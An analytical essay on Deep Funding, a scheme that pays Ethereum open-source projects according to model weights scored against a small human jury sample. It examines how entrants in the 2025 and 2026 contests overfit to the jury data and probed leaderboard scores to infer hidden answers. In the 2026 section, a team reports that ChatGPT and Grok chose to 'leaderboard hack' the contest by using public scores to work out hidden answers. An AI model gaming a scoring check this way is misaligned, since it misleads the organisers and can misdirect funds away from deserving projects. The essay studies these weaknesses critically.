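# Gaming the jury sample in Deep Funding: how model builders and funded projects exploit it, and which remedies work

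## How Deep Funding turns a jury's sample into payments

Deep Funding is a method for dividing money among open-source software projects. Anyone can submit a full list of proposed shares, usually the output of an AI or statistical model. A small human jury then judges a few of the projects, and the organisers divide the money according to the submission, or blend of submissions, that comes closest to the jury's judgments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, conceived the method. Its rounds have so far funded software that Ethereum depends on, including the programs that run the network, developer tools, and the general-purpose libraries that these use.

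The organisers explain the idea with a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but only grades 100. Several automatic graders each mark all 1,000, and the one that agrees best with the teacher's 100 grades sets the final marks for everyone. The people who built the graders don't know which 100 the teacher marked, so they have to do a decent job on all of them. The scheme depends on this secrecy, because someone who finds out which 100 the teacher marked can win without grading well. Someone who works out that the teacher favours neat handwriting can do the same.

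### From a graph to a payment

The money flows along a dependency graph, a map of which projects rely on which others. *Deep Funding*, the specification of the method by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, puts a target (Ethereum as a whole) at the top, then the "seed" projects that Ethereum depends on directly, then each seed project's own dependencies. Each link, or edge, has a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.2 on the edge from X to Y means that Y deserves 20% of the credit for X. The weights of X's dependencies must sum to 1, so one dependency can gain share only if others lose it.

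Each seed project also has an originality score, the share of its credit that belongs to its own work. The rest goes to its dependencies. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the Brave browser might get 0.2, since its developers built it on Chromium, while Solidity, a programming language with few dependencies, might get 0.8.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' plan for a $350,000 round, gives a worked example. (GG24 is round 24 of Gitcoin Grants, a long-running series of funding rounds for Ethereum projects.) Suppose go-ethereum, a program for running an Ethereum node, has a weight of 0.1 and an originality score of 80%. Its branch of the graph receives $35,000, and go-ethereum keeps $28,000 of that and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A library with a quarter of the credit among those dependencies would get $1,750 ($350,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25). If other seed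 projects also depend on the library, it receives money from them too.

In late May 2025 the organisers described a first pilot covering about 4,300 repositories (online folders that hold a project's code), which were 34 seed projects and their dependencies. They planned on 50 to 70 jurors. By then Buterin had committed over $170,000 for the projects, and the model builders had a prize pool of $30,000. Gitcoin's March 2026 overview, *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)*, lists the same $170,000 for projects but a larger total of $250,000, and a graph of about 40,000 edges.

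Jurors judge which of two projects matters more and by how many times, because no juror can say offhand what share of Ethereum's credit a compiler deserves. Each answer is a pairwise comparison, and the projects or edges that jurors have judged make up the jury sample. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), written by a volunteer who helped design the voting, reports that 51 jurors cast 611 votes in the pilot between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025. Of these, 402 concerned 35 seed projects and 209 concerned dependencies further down. Those 209 votes covered 144 of roughly 5,000 dependencies, or about 3%, so payments to the other 97% are based entirely on extrapolation.

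Allocator models, which are any programs, AI or statistical, that propose edge weights, extrapolate from the jury's sample. Entrants submit weights for the whole graph, and the organisers rank the entries by how closely they match the jury. The pilot's plan was to blend the most accurate models and pay their builders in proportion, so that a model making up 30% of the blend would earn 30% of the prize pool. A simpler trial run in late 2025 drew 30 entries for 45 repositories, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers split the funds by the winning model's weights alone, so the top of the ranking determined how much each project received as well as who won the prize.

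### Scoring a model against a juror

One entrant, duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the forum thread where competitors explained their methods, set out the scoring rule of the 2025 contest. For each comparison, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the model's two weights, subtract the logarithm of the juror's multiplier, and square the result. The error is the average over all the comparisons, and the lowest error wins:

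error = average of [ln(w_A / w_B) − ln m]²

Suppose a model gives project A a weight of 0.10 and project B a weight of 0.05, and a juror says that A is worth 5 times as much as B. The model's ratio is 2, so this comparison adds (ln 5 − ln 2)² ≈ 0.84. If the juror had instead said that B is worth 5 times as much as A, the model would also have had the direction wrong, and the comparison would have added (ln 5 + ln 2)² ≈ 5.3. Because of the logarithms, overshooting the juror's ratio by a factor of 2.5 adds the same amount as undershooting it by that factor.

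The rule has two properties that matter for gaming. First, a single enthusiastic juror can outweigh dozens of moderate ones. Jurors in the pilot could enter multipliers up to 1,024, and a juror who enters 1,024 where the model has 2 adds about 39 to the sum, as much as 46 errors of the size in the example. Second, only ratios between judged projects enter the formula. An entrant could give half of the money to a project that no juror had looked at, and shrink every other weight in proportion, without changing the error. The only obstacle is that the entrant does not know which projects the jury has judged.

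The organisers therefore keep part of the jury data back. A team of late entrants, writing in the same thread as duemelin, quoted the contest's rule that if a juror makes 30 judgments, ten go to each of three sets. Entrants can download the first set and train their models on it. The second is used to score the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the contest. The third, the private holdout, stays hidden and decides the final ranking. The team found that the split was uneven for some jurors but close to the plan overall. The organisers later published 628 comparisons from the trial run. Of these, 407 had been available for training or public validation, leaving 221 for the private ranking.

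The holdout is meant to detect overfitting, which is matching the judged sample closely in ways that do not carry over to unjudged cases. Memorising the training answers does not help an entrant on comparisons outside the training file. The public leaderboard gives weaker protection, because entrants can learn a little about the hidden answers from every score it returns.

### From many comparisons to one set of weights

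Jurors contradict one another and themselves. Suppose they say that A is worth 4 times B, that B is worth 2 times C, and that A is worth 4 times C. The first two statements imply that A is worth 8 times C, so no set of weights can satisfy all three.

The standard solution is to fit a model of the Bradley-Terry type. The original Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a hidden strength and uses the difference between two strengths to calculate the chance that one competitor beats the other. Deep Funding's jurors supply a multiplier as well as a winner, so entrants used a continuous version. Each project gets a strength s, the predicted log-ratio for a pair is s_A − s_B, and a computer finds the strengths that minimize the squared errors. The softmax function then converts the strengths into shares that sum to 1 by raising e to each strength and dividing by the total.

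In the three-project case, the fit spreads the contradiction evenly across the three comparisons. It puts A at about 3.2 times B, B at 1.6 times C, and A at 5 times C, which gives weights of 0.66, 0.21 and 0.13. No juror gave any of these ratios, but together they are the closest consistent fit to the jurors' answers.

duemelin ran this procedure on 374 comparisons among 45 repositories and used no other information about the projects. The error came to 4.22. Its square root is about 2.05, which in ordinary terms means a typical miss by a factor of nearly 8. And this was the best possible fit: with one strength per project, no choice of weights does better on those comparisons. The remaining error is a measure of how far the jurors were from any consistent set of weights.

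The choice of fitting method also affects how much each project receives. The late team used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large strengths and so pulls projects with few comparisons towards the average. Another option is the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a juror who gives extreme multipliers has less influence. David Gasquez, who took part as a model builder, complains in his notes, *Deep Funding*, that the aggregation formula has a very large effect on what projects receive and that nobody has settled who should choose it. He reports that the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals (the documents in which developers specify changes to Ethereum) got 30% under the Huber loss in the pilot, a share that jurors themselves found unreasonable. It got 17% in duemelin's squared-error fit. On a pot of $350,000, that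 gap would be worth about $46,000 to the project, though the two fits may well have used different jury data, so the formula may not explain all of it.

### True value, the jury's estimate, and bias

Yeung and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The true value w is the share a project deserves, which they accept nobody can measure in practice. The jury's estimate ŵ is the share calculated from the jurors' comparisons. The juror bias b is the predictable difference between the two, so ŵ equals w + b on average. Each jury also adds noise, which averages out over many jurors but not over a few dozen.

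The jury analysis gives some idea of how noisy the jurors' choices are. When exactly two jurors had judged the same pair, they picked the same winner 63% of the time for seed projects (60 pairs) and 89% of the time for the more varied dependencies (28 pairs). Random picks would agree half the time. If jurors err independently and equally often on every pair, each juror picks the better project about 75% of the time for seed projects and 94% of the time for dependencies. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but agreement is above chance in both groups and much weaker for seed projects, where the largest sums are at stake.

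However, agreement between jurors cannot reveal a bias they share. Two jurors who both overrate famous projects will agree with each other. The private holdout cannot reveal this bias either, because the contest's rule divided each juror's answers among all three sets, so a model tuned to those jurors' habits will also do well on their hidden answers. A good score on the holdout is evidence that a model predicts ŵ, but whether it also predicts w depends on the size of b, which nobody knows.

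The purpose of the contest is to learn what jurors value. If experts consistently rate shared standards above convenience tools, a model that learns this and applies it to thousands of unjudged libraries is doing what the organisers pay for. Entrants can also raise their scores by exploiting b, the noise, or knowledge of which edges are in the sample, which doesn't serve that purpose. For example, an entrant who adds weight to every project with a famous name, because jurors recognise the name, gets closer to ŵ and further from w.

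The border is clear in the notation, but the reviewers who judged the 2025 write-ups disagreed about where it ran in practice. Allan Niemerg built an AI persona for each juror. One reviewer called this gaming the system because the task was to calculate weights for repositories, though the committee still gave Niemerg a special $500 prize. A different reviewer criticised another entrant for trying to "do better" than the jurors when the contest was meant to mimic them and so scale up their decisions. The first reviewer had a point about what the money is for, but the second seems closer to how the contest pays, since the formula contains only ŵ.

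The bias also depends on who sits on the jury and what they see before they vote. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, for example, describes AI-generated weights developed to help jurors in a newer voting app. The bias carries over to the prediction market that Deep Funding has since adopted, where traders bet on what the jury would say.

### Goodhart's law and four ways to game the sample

Economists and AI researchers discuss this kind of gap as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects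 lucky noise. This happens with any inexact measure, and the top scorer among 30 entries is probably both good and lucky. The extremal kind appears when selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a formula that fits 35 well-known seed projects is applied to thousands of obscure libraries. The causal kind arises when the people in charge intervene on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that breaks its connection to the goal, like a teacher who raises test scores by changing the grades. The adversarial kind requires someone else with their own aims, who can work through any of the other three mechanisms. The paper's example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

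El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from pushing a measure too far depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by extreme amounts. Pushing too far does nothing for the goal when extreme divergences are rare, but makes the outcome worse when they are common enough (a long-tailed distribution). Nobody seems to have checked which case applies to Deep Funding, though its multipliers of up to 1,024 are some cause for concern.

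In Deep Funding the adversarial kind matters most, because both the model builders and the projects can gain money. This puts them under Goodhart pressure, the incentive to raise a measured score in ways that don't improve what it is meant to measure. Model builders can fit their weights to the sampled comparisons they have seen or can infer, including the noise, without trying to get the rest of the graph right. They can also predict the jurors' judgments instead of the projects' value, which works whenever b is large and regular enough to learn.

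Funded projects can raise their payments without building a model. They can lobby jurors, which changes ŵ at its source, so that even an honest model will pass the favouritism on to the payments. They can also inflate the visible activity from which jurors and models infer value. One entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* warned that repositories could do this with artificial commits (recorded changes to the code) or inflated usage. Gitcoin also lists needless dependencies and copies of popular projects as threats, which would distort the graph before any juror or model sees it.

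## The 2025 contest: fitting models to a few hundred jury comparisons

In the 2025 trial run, the organisers asked entrants for weights for 45 Ethereum repositories. In the opening post of the forum thread, they had invited models of the whole dependency graph, with a deadline of 30 June. Entrants had to publish a detailed write-up to share in the $30,000 prize pool, and the organisers set aside another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design. The contest ran past June, and by the end one team, Omniacs.DAO, was complaining of changes to the data, the objective, the jurors, the scoring rule and the deadline.

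The organisers paid out the trial's money through Drips, a service for sending funds to open-source projects. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they then used the winning model to choose entrants for the GG24 round. The model picked 80 repositories from a list of 201, and the organisers cut these to 53 by hand. They added 44 repositories from the trial and Deep Funding's own, which made 98. The winning model also supplied the starting prices for all 98 in the market that divides the round's $350,000. A new project's entry therefore depended partly on a model that the organisers had chosen for how well it matched jurors' judgments of 45 other projects.

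### How thin the data were

David Gasquez examined the training file in his write-up. It held 407 comparisons by 37 jurors and covered 47 repositories, slightly more than the official list. The jurors had judged 321 of the 1,081 possible pairs. Of those 321 pairs, 252 (78.5%) had only one juror's opinion. Where two or more jurors had judged the same pair, they all picked the same winner 58% of the time.

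The comparisons were also spread unevenly among jurors. The median juror made 12, the least active made two, and the six busiest made 28% of the total. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, though he had worried that some would. The jurors' multipliers were much less reliable. Jurors who agreed on which project was better often disagreed widely on how much better it was.

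To test how much the result depended on any one juror, he removed each juror in turn and recalculated the weights with the contest's own method. Removing the juror labelled L1Juror8, who had made 17 comparisons (about 4% of the total), changed the weights by 33.5% on average. Removing the next most influential juror, who had made 23, changed them by only 5.5%.

L1Juror8 gave extreme multipliers, which have more effect when data are sparse. Suppose the other projects' weights are already settled and project B has 2% of the total. Project C then enters with a single comparison, against B. Nothing else constrains C, so the fit satisfies that comparison exactly. If the juror says C is worth twice as much as B, C gets 3.8% of the money. If the juror says ten times, C gets 16.7%, and every other project receives 13% less than it would have under the first answer. With five or six other comparisons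 involving C, the tenfold answer would have much less effect.

A project trying to game the jury could gain a lot from just one juror who likes large numbers, especially if few others had looked at the project. There is no sign that anyone tried this in 2025. The sensitivity test measures only how much one person's answers can move the weights, so L1Juror8's answers may have been sincere, and even right.

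More comparisons would help, but they take up experts' time. In the earlier pilot, jurors took a median of 2.8 minutes over each pair of seed projects, according to *deepfunding jury analysis*. At that rate, the pilot's 402 votes on seed projects took about 19 hours. The analysis found little evidence that longer thinking led to better decisions, so it recommends asking jurors for more and quicker judgments. Even so, Gasquez's notes list the cost of collecting comparisons among Deep Funding's open problems. There were still too few comparisons for the number of projects the following year, when he described the jurors' signal as "even sparsier and weaker" in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the thread for the 2026 contest.

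### Fitting the formula and nothing else

Many early entrants expected outside data to make up for the shortage of jury comparisons. They trained models to predict the jurors' answers from GitHub stars, commit counts and measures of how central each project was in the dependency graph. One entrant, who signed as summer, also added "A beats C" to the training data wherever the jurors had said that A beat B and B beat C, which produced more examples but no new information about the jurors' opinions.

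duemelin went the other way, with a short script that used only the jurors' comparisons. To duemelin, GitHub statistics were only noisy stand-ins for what jurors value, while the scoring formula was known exactly. The script gave 55% of all the weight to five repositories: the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, go-ethereum, Solidity and two sets of technical specifications. Most people who know Ethereum would recognise that list as its foundations.

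Further down, the weights look more accidental. The script gave 3.1% to checkpointz, a small tool that provides new nodes with a recent starting point for catching up with the network. That is more than it gave to Prysm or Reth, two of the programs that run the network. A few generous comparisons could easily produce such a result, though duemelin does not say how many comparisons checkpointz had.

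Other entrants also came to favour the simple fit. A reviewer praised zoul404, whose write-up came first in the committee's list of winners, for explaining why a Bradley-Terry model suited the data better than machine learning with many features. khawaish1902 tried several models and concluded that direct optimisation beat elaborate features when training data were scarce. Gasquez tested regression, random forests and other standard methods on GitHub data and on numerical summaries of each repository's text, but none did well on comparisons he had held back. He wrote that anyone who minimised the contest's error on the training file would have placed in the top three.

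He added that this approach "doesn't generalize at all". The fit produces one number for each repository in the data and contains no information about why jurors prefer one project to another, so it cannot score a new library. Deep Funding needs scores for thousands of new libraries, and the organisers later applied the winning model to 201 repositories from outside the contest. A plain fit could not have done that, so either the winner or the organisers must have added further information about the projects.

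The direct fit openly estimates what the jurors collectively think, so it would be unfair to call it cheating. But the organisers could have run the same script themselves in a few seconds, without a contest. Gasquez asks in his notes why the projects shouldn't be paid from the jurors' comparisons if those comparisons already connect all the projects. The reason to involve model builders is that they might predict judgments on projects the jury never saw. The contest could not test whether they did, because the jurors had already compared its 45 repositories.

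### A provisional top ten that earned nothing

kwachunling's entry shows how little a good position during the contest could mean. kwachunling used a graph neural network, a type of model that calculates a value for each point in a network partly from the points it is connected to. The points here were the 45 repositories, each with a few statistics such as stars and age, and a connection meant that some juror had compared the two. The entry ranked in the top ten on the provisional leaderboard and earned no points at all on the final one. kwachunling concluded that the model had overfit.

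The published code partly supports that. It fits more than 1,000 parameters to a few hundred comparisons and holds none out for testing. But the network, like duemelin's script, gives each repository one score, and the script finds the set of scores that fits the comparisons as closely as possible. The network therefore cannot fit the same comparisons more closely than the script does. If fitting the training comparisons too closely were the only problem, the script should have failed at least as badly.

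Luck is another possible explanation. kwachunling had submitted other kinds of model before this one. Someone who submits several models and picks the one with the best provisional rank will tend to pick one that happened to suit the public comparisons, and that luck does not carry over to the hidden ones. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without bad intent.

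### Two ways to climb the public leaderboard

Towards the end of the contest, the organisers added the public test answers to the training file, so anyone could fit a model to the same comparisons that determined the public ranking. A team writing from Bhutan, innotech-ai, discovered the contest with about five hours left. They had no time to collect GitHub data, so they ran a simple ridge regression on all the jury answers in the file and took first place on the public leaderboard. They knew they had overfit to the public answers and were surprised that nobody else seemed to have tried it. A reviewer later remarked that the entry "didn't achieve great results".

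This also makes Gasquez's top-three claim harder to interpret. He does not specify in his write-up whether he meant the public or the final ranking. His training file had 407 comparisons, the number the organisers give for the training and public sets together. A model fitted directly to those comparisons would almost automatically place high in the public ranking. A top-three place in the final ranking would be much more impressive, because the model would have had to predict answers it had never seen.

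The Bhutanese team also tried to infer the hidden answers from a pattern in the visible ones. Its members noticed that repositories which won often also appeared in more comparisons, and reasoned that the voting software might be showing important projects more often. In that case, a repository with many wins but few visible comparisons probably had more comparisons in the hidden set, and had probably lost some of them. The team lowered the weights of such repositories, but this made its predictions worse in cross-validation (repeated tests on visible data held back from the fit). The reasoning is still a warning, because if the choice of pairs does depend on how good the projects are, the visible comparisons could be used to infer something about the hidden ones.

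Omniacs.DAO deliberately overfit to the public leaderboard and finished sixth on the final one. The team started with an ordinary model, but after so many changes to the contest, it decided that the public leaderboard was the only fairly stable source of information left. It then adjusted its weights to improve its public score. The team called this "grey hat", a term for hackers who bend the rules without meaning harm. It wanted to win a prize and to see whether the method would reveal which packages mattered most to the jurors.

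A reviewer noted that the team had also created dummy accounts and tried to game the submission process, but thought this had not directly helped its scores. Extra accounts help with this kind of search when a platform limits how often each account can submit. Another reviewer found the write-up very entertaining but hesitated to recommend a top place for a team that admitted to the "sin" of overfitting. The committee still gave Omniacs.DAO one of its five $2,000 write-up prizes, because it was judging insight, not performance. The award is easy to defend, since it gave the organisers a public account of a weakness in their contest. The separate performance prizes are more of a problem because they depended on leaderboard rank.

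The team's sixth place among 30 entries is consistent with the search having worked, because the public and private sets shared the same jurors and repositories. It isn't proof, since a decent starting model might have done as well. Leaderboard search returned in 2026, when the same team said in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that it had earlier "bent the rules a tad".

### Nine language models in place of a jury

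Gasquez spent much of the contest at the top of the public leaderboard without training on the jurors' answers. He writes in *Ranking with Agents* (2025) that the competition led him to ask whether a group of language-model agents could rank any set of items consistently. He built *Arbitron*, which gives pairs of items to several models and turns their choices into weights.

For the contest he used nine models, among them GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Qwen and Mistral. Each model received two repositories at a time, with their descriptions and statistics, and judged which had contributed more to the Ethereum ecosystem. It could also search the web and look at GitHub. The panel made 612 comparisons, 50% more than the jurors' file contained. He then ran the contest's own fitting procedure on the panel's comparisons as though jurors had made them.

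The result held first place on the public leaderboard most of the time. When the organisers added repositories, Gasquez wrote short descriptions of the new ones and had the agents compare them. Fitting a model directly to the jury data would have meant waiting for jurors to make those comparisons. He also tried mixing the jurors' comparisons with the agents', but to his surprise, this did not improve his leaderboard score.

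This is the best evidence from the contest that a model can scale up a jury's judgment, because the panel predicted the jurors' answers without copying them. But the public leaderboard is also a source of jury data, and Gasquez used some feedback from it while polishing his entry. He blended several sets of weights, smoothed them, reshaped them to a standard curve, and asked two language models to correct them as Ethereum experts. Only the blending helped on the final leaderboard. Running several hundred comparisons through several models is also not cheap, and the full graph has thousands of dependencies.

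The panel's agreement with the jury may partly reflect a shared preference for famous projects, which would raise the panel's score. The project page for Arbitron promises "less biased outcomes" from combining models with different perspectives. Combining models may reduce the quirks of any single one, but all nine learned from much the same public text, where famous projects get most of the attention, and the jurors know the same reputations.

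### The same jurors on both sides of the split

innotech-ai reported that the share of each juror's comparisons visible to entrants varied, although under the contest's three-way split it should have been about two-thirds once the public answers were added to the training file. One juror had eight comparisons in the training data and two in the test data, and another's were split about evenly. The team ran the voting app and read its source code, but the data was split elsewhere after leaving the app, and the team could find no description of how this was done.

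They argued that whoever chooses the hidden comparisons can influence who wins, and therefore which weights decide the payments, and that entrants should have no reason to wonder whether this has happened. They did not accuse anyone of manipulation. The five reviewers who commented on the write-up did not respond to the complaint.

The figures are consistent with a random split. If each of a juror's ten comparisons had a two-in-three chance of going into the visible data, eight or more would end up there about 30% of the time. The overall totals are also close to two to one. The most likely explanation is that someone randomised individual comparisons without balancing them for each juror. That still breaks the published rule, and in a data set this small it could change the ranking. Publishing the code for the split would have shown how it was done.

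A perfectly even split would have had a more serious weakness, because entrants could have worked out whose answers were in the hidden set. L1Juror8 had 17 visible comparisons, so under the rule about eight more should have been hidden. Because the formula squares errors, those eight could have had a disproportionate effect on the score. An entrant who leaned towards L1Juror8's preferences would have had a good chance of improving their final score, whether or not those preferences were sensible. This also made it more worthwhile to model jurors individually, as Niemerg did with his AI personas.

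At least one team, innotech-ai, reasoned that jurors who appeared rarely in the visible data would also appear rarely in the hidden data, so their answers might be safe to ignore. Dropping those jurors' data made the predictions worse, and the team decided that with so few comparisons, every one was worth keeping. In this case the shortage of data protected the contest a little, because it gave entrants a reason to use every juror's answers.

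The organisers could instead have held back whole jurors, so that entrants had to predict the choices of people they had no data on. Gasquez tested his own models this way as well as on random comparisons. Holding back whole repositories would be a harder test and closer to Deep Funding's purpose, since most dependencies will never come before a juror. A direct fit would fail that test. But with only 37 jurors and 47 repositories, either hidden group would be small. If L1Juror8 had been one of a dozen hidden jurors, that juror's extreme answers might have determined who won.

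After the contest, Gasquez analysed all the available comparisons, including the private ones. In his notes, he describes them as inconsistent, noisy and low in statistical power, and he names the outsized influence of "messy jurors" as an open problem. He had expected this after seeing how far the weights moved when he removed one juror from the data.

As a remedy, *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* (2025) proposes judging any way of setting weights by its agreement with all the jurors' comparisons, not only a private subset. It recommends a scoring formula that resists outliers and penalises a lopsided split, such as 99 to 1, when the jurors were divided. It also recommends testing every elaborate method against a simple one, such as random weights or a list that an expert writes in ten minutes. The 2025 contest did not make that comparison, so nobody knows whether its winner would have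 beaten the expert's list.

Scoring on all 628 published comparisons, instead of 221, would make better use of scarce judgments. But it would also reward memorising, because fitting weights directly to those comparisons gives the lowest possible error on them. The proposal can therefore work as a contest only if entrants commit to their weights before they see any of the comparisons. The organisers have more comparisons that they have not yet published, and these would be more useful for such a test than the ones everyone has already studied.

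## The 2026 contest: using leaderboard scores to find the jury's answers

The GG24 contest opened on 9 March 2026 on Pond, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The organisers hoped model builders would test their weights there before risking money in the prediction market that divides the round's $350,000. The contest had three levels, one for each number that goes into a payment. At Level I, entrants divided Ethereum's credit among the 98 chosen repositories. At Level II, they gave each of the 98 an originality score between 0 and 1. At Level III, they divided the credit for each of 83 repositories among its dependencies, for a total of 3,677 weights.

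The jury's answers were again scarce. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' description of the round, lists about 200 comparisons for Level I, 50 judgments of originality and 240 comparisons of dependencies. More arrived during the contest. Entrants saw a public score after each submission, and several spent weeks using those scores to work out the jury's answers.

### What the scores measured

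Entrants described the Level I scoring rule in two ways. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, collinsaondongu described a Huber loss on the ratios between projects, which Rohith called the official evaluation. Others described a plain sum of absolute errors. Umer Farooq reconciled the two by saying that the organisers use the Huber loss to turn the jurors' comparisons into a single set of jury weights, then score each entry by adding up the absolute differences between its weights and the jury's. duemelin listed the same steps for Level III.

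Omniacs.DAO's result also supports this reading. It improved its Level I score by giving some projects zero weight. Under a rule based on the logarithms of ratios, a zero produces an infinite error, so that entry should have come last unless the software silently replaced the zeros.

The score is the sum of absolute errors, so each misplaced dollar counts twice, once for the project that gets too much and once for the project that gets too little. Half the score is therefore the share of the money that an entry would give to the wrong projects, assuming the jury's weights are correct. An entry with a Level I score of 0.36 would misplace 18% of the money, or $63,000 of the $350,000.

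Level II used the average absolute error per repository. At Level III, the public score was the sum of absolute errors over a repository's dependencies, averaged over the repositories the organisers had chosen to score. Entrants learned only near the end that there were just three such repositories.

### Level II: one number for everyone

Contestants can learn the jury's average score by submitting 0 for every repository. The leaderboard reports the average absolute error, and each error then equals the jury's hidden score for that repository. *Field Notebook*, an unsigned account of Level II, reports a result of about 0.77. The organisers' sample file averaged 0.51. Shifting its scores up to an average of 0.77, without changing the order of the projects, cut its error from about 0.29 to 0.1382.

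The same entrant also tried to improve the order. Four AI agents rated the repositories against the organisers' rubric, in which a thin wrapper around other people's code gets about 0.2 and a mostly original project gets 0.8. A fifth agent reviewed the results. The resulting file had the same average of 0.77 but scored 0.1843, a third worse than the file that kept the original order. The agents may have ranked the projects badly, but spreading the scores out also increases the absolute error unless the order is good enough. With so few answers available, giving every project nearly the same score was safer.

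After trying several simple patterns, Omniacs.DAO submitted 0.76 for all 98 repositories and got a top score. This entry contains no information about any particular project. If the organisers used it for payments, a thin wrapper that the jury rated at 0.2 would keep 76% of its money instead of 20%. If the wrapper and its dependencies had $10,000 to share, the dependencies would lose $5,600.

The team then searched more widely by submitting random sets of scores, recording the results, and fitting statistical models to estimate which changes would help. Near the end, the models stopped yielding improvements, and the team did better by blending its best files. It was third on the public leaderboard when it wrote its account.

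Casuwyt went much further and reduced the error from 0.4920 to 0.0107 in 34 days. Casuwyt attributes this to public information about the repositories and reports using 16 published jury scores only to calibrate the model. But 0.0107 is the model's error on those same 16 repositories, so it is weak evidence about the other 82. The error had also already fallen to 0.038 by about 18 May, around when the organisers released the Level III answers. If they released the Level II answers then too, most of the earlier calibration probably relied on leaderboard scores rather than the published scores.

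### Level I: zero for the last 29 projects

Omniacs.DAO deliberately overfit to the leaderboard in 2025. In 2026, the team bought subscriptions to ChatGPT and Grok and let them choose the strategy. According to the team's account in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, both chatbots settled on starting from a good public file, making controlled changes, and using each new score as a hint about what to change next. The team wrote that the AI "wanted to leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it". ChatGPT was discussing the contest with people who had done much the same thing the year before, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea was its own.

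The Level I search started from a full set of weights that scored 0.3626. Then a file was accidentally cut short, the missing weights apparently counted as zero, and the score improved. The team then did this deliberately, keeping the weights of roughly the first 69 repositories in the file and leaving the last 29 blank, which lowered the score to 0.3275. Dozens of further files, most of which gave extra weight to eight language and security libraries, lowered it only to 0.3263. Leaving weights blank therefore accounted for about 97% of the total improvement. The team was in first place when it wrote this up.

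The score doesn't prove the write-up's conclusion that the jury penalises weight on low-impact projects. Suppose an entrant gives a project 1% and the jury gives it 0.4%. Replacing the 1% with zero reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.4 points. Zero is closer than any guess that is more than twice the jury's figure, even when the jury thinks the project deserves some weight. The starting file may have given the 29 projects too much weight. Jurors may also not have compared some of them yet, or the scoring software may have skipped blank rows, in which case the improvement would have nothing to do with the jury's opinion.

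Absolute error also favours zeros when an entrant is unsure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the jury gives a project nothing and a 40% chance that it gives the project 1%. The expected share is 0.4%, or $1,400 of the $350,000. But predicting 0.4% has an expected error of 0.48 percentage points, while predicting zero has an expected error of only 0.4. In general, an entrant minimises expected error by predicting the median of the shares they think the jury might give, and for a small project the median can easily be zero.

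If the organisers paid by these weights, as they paid by the winner's weights in the 2025 trial, 29 projects would receive nothing. Removing their weights lowered the score by 0.0351, so the starting file must have given them at least 3.5% of the total between them, assuming that blanks counted as zeros and the other weights stayed the same. That is at least $12,000, or a little over $400 per project. These projects would also have no money to pass on to their dependencies. By duemelin's count, 69% of the 1,953 dependencies at Level III appear under only one repository, so many of those affected would have no other source of funds.

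The first project after the cut was IntelliJ-Solidity, a plugin for writing smart contracts in a popular code editor. It fell after the cut because cutting the file at that point happened to improve the score, and nobody seems to have asked whether the project deserved to get nothing.

In GG24, market prices decide the payments, so the zeros in a winning contest entry would not have set them directly. But the organisers had already used the trial's winning model to choose projects and set starting prices, and a winning file with 29 blanks could do harm if they reused it in the same way. At least one entrant, Mmezirim, also uploaded contest predictions to the market as trades.

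Other entrants also drew conclusions about the jury from changes in their scores. collinsaondongu scored the repositories by hand, then repeatedly adjusted one setting that controls how unequal the weights are. The score improved each time the weights became more unequal, until Solidity alone had about 37% of the total, or roughly $130,000. collinsaondongu took this as a sign that the jury agreed with the more unequal weights. The file still scored 1.1930, which under the absolute-error rule would mean that about 60% of the money was misallocated.

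An ordinary model had little chance of matching the Omniacs.DAO search. i-anasop built one from features such as the repositories' age, size, activity and role. Its error was 0.477 when it predicted each project's jury weight without using that weight. This figure and the Omniacs.DAO one may come from different batches of jury data, but anyone looking only at the leaderboard would prefer the file with the blanks.

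### Level III: three repositories out of 83

At Level III, the public score was based on 162 jury weights for the dependencies of checkpointz, Prysm and Hardhat (a toolkit for developing smart contracts). That was about 4% of the 3,677 weights that entrants had to supply. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, i-anasop reports that changing the weights of other repositories had no effect on the score.

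That result undermines the secrecy on which Deep Funding depends, because entrants can work out which repositories are in the public sample. If changing the value submitted for a repository does not affect the score, that repository is outside the sample, and an entrant who only cares about the public score can ignore it.

Another entrant, who signed as Ash, confirmed the rule after the organisers published the answers. Ash's model had a total error of 1.2043 on the three repositories. A third of that is 0.4014, close to the leaderboard score of 0.4007.

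The task was even smaller than finding 162 numbers, because the jury gave most of the credit to a few dependencies. Three dependencies had 97% of the credit for checkpointz, four had 70% for Prysm, and six had 73% for Hardhat. These 13 numbers covered about 80% of the weight on which everyone's public score depended. An entrant who wanted to lead needed to find far fewer than the full 3,677 weights, though Ash was right that a handful of scores could never determine them all.

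Omniacs.DAO's chatbots found part of this pattern without identifying the reason for it. In their Level III search, they found that a small group of repositories produced most of the gains, so they concentrated on those. The team had started from the seed weights, a set of AI-generated weights published by the organisers. According to i-anasop's figures, the unchanged seed weights score about 0.346, so the search reduced the error by less than 1%, to 0.3428. Others did much better. duemelin's write-up lists earlier files with scores of about 0.19, which it attributes to step-by-step adjustment against the public evaluation set.

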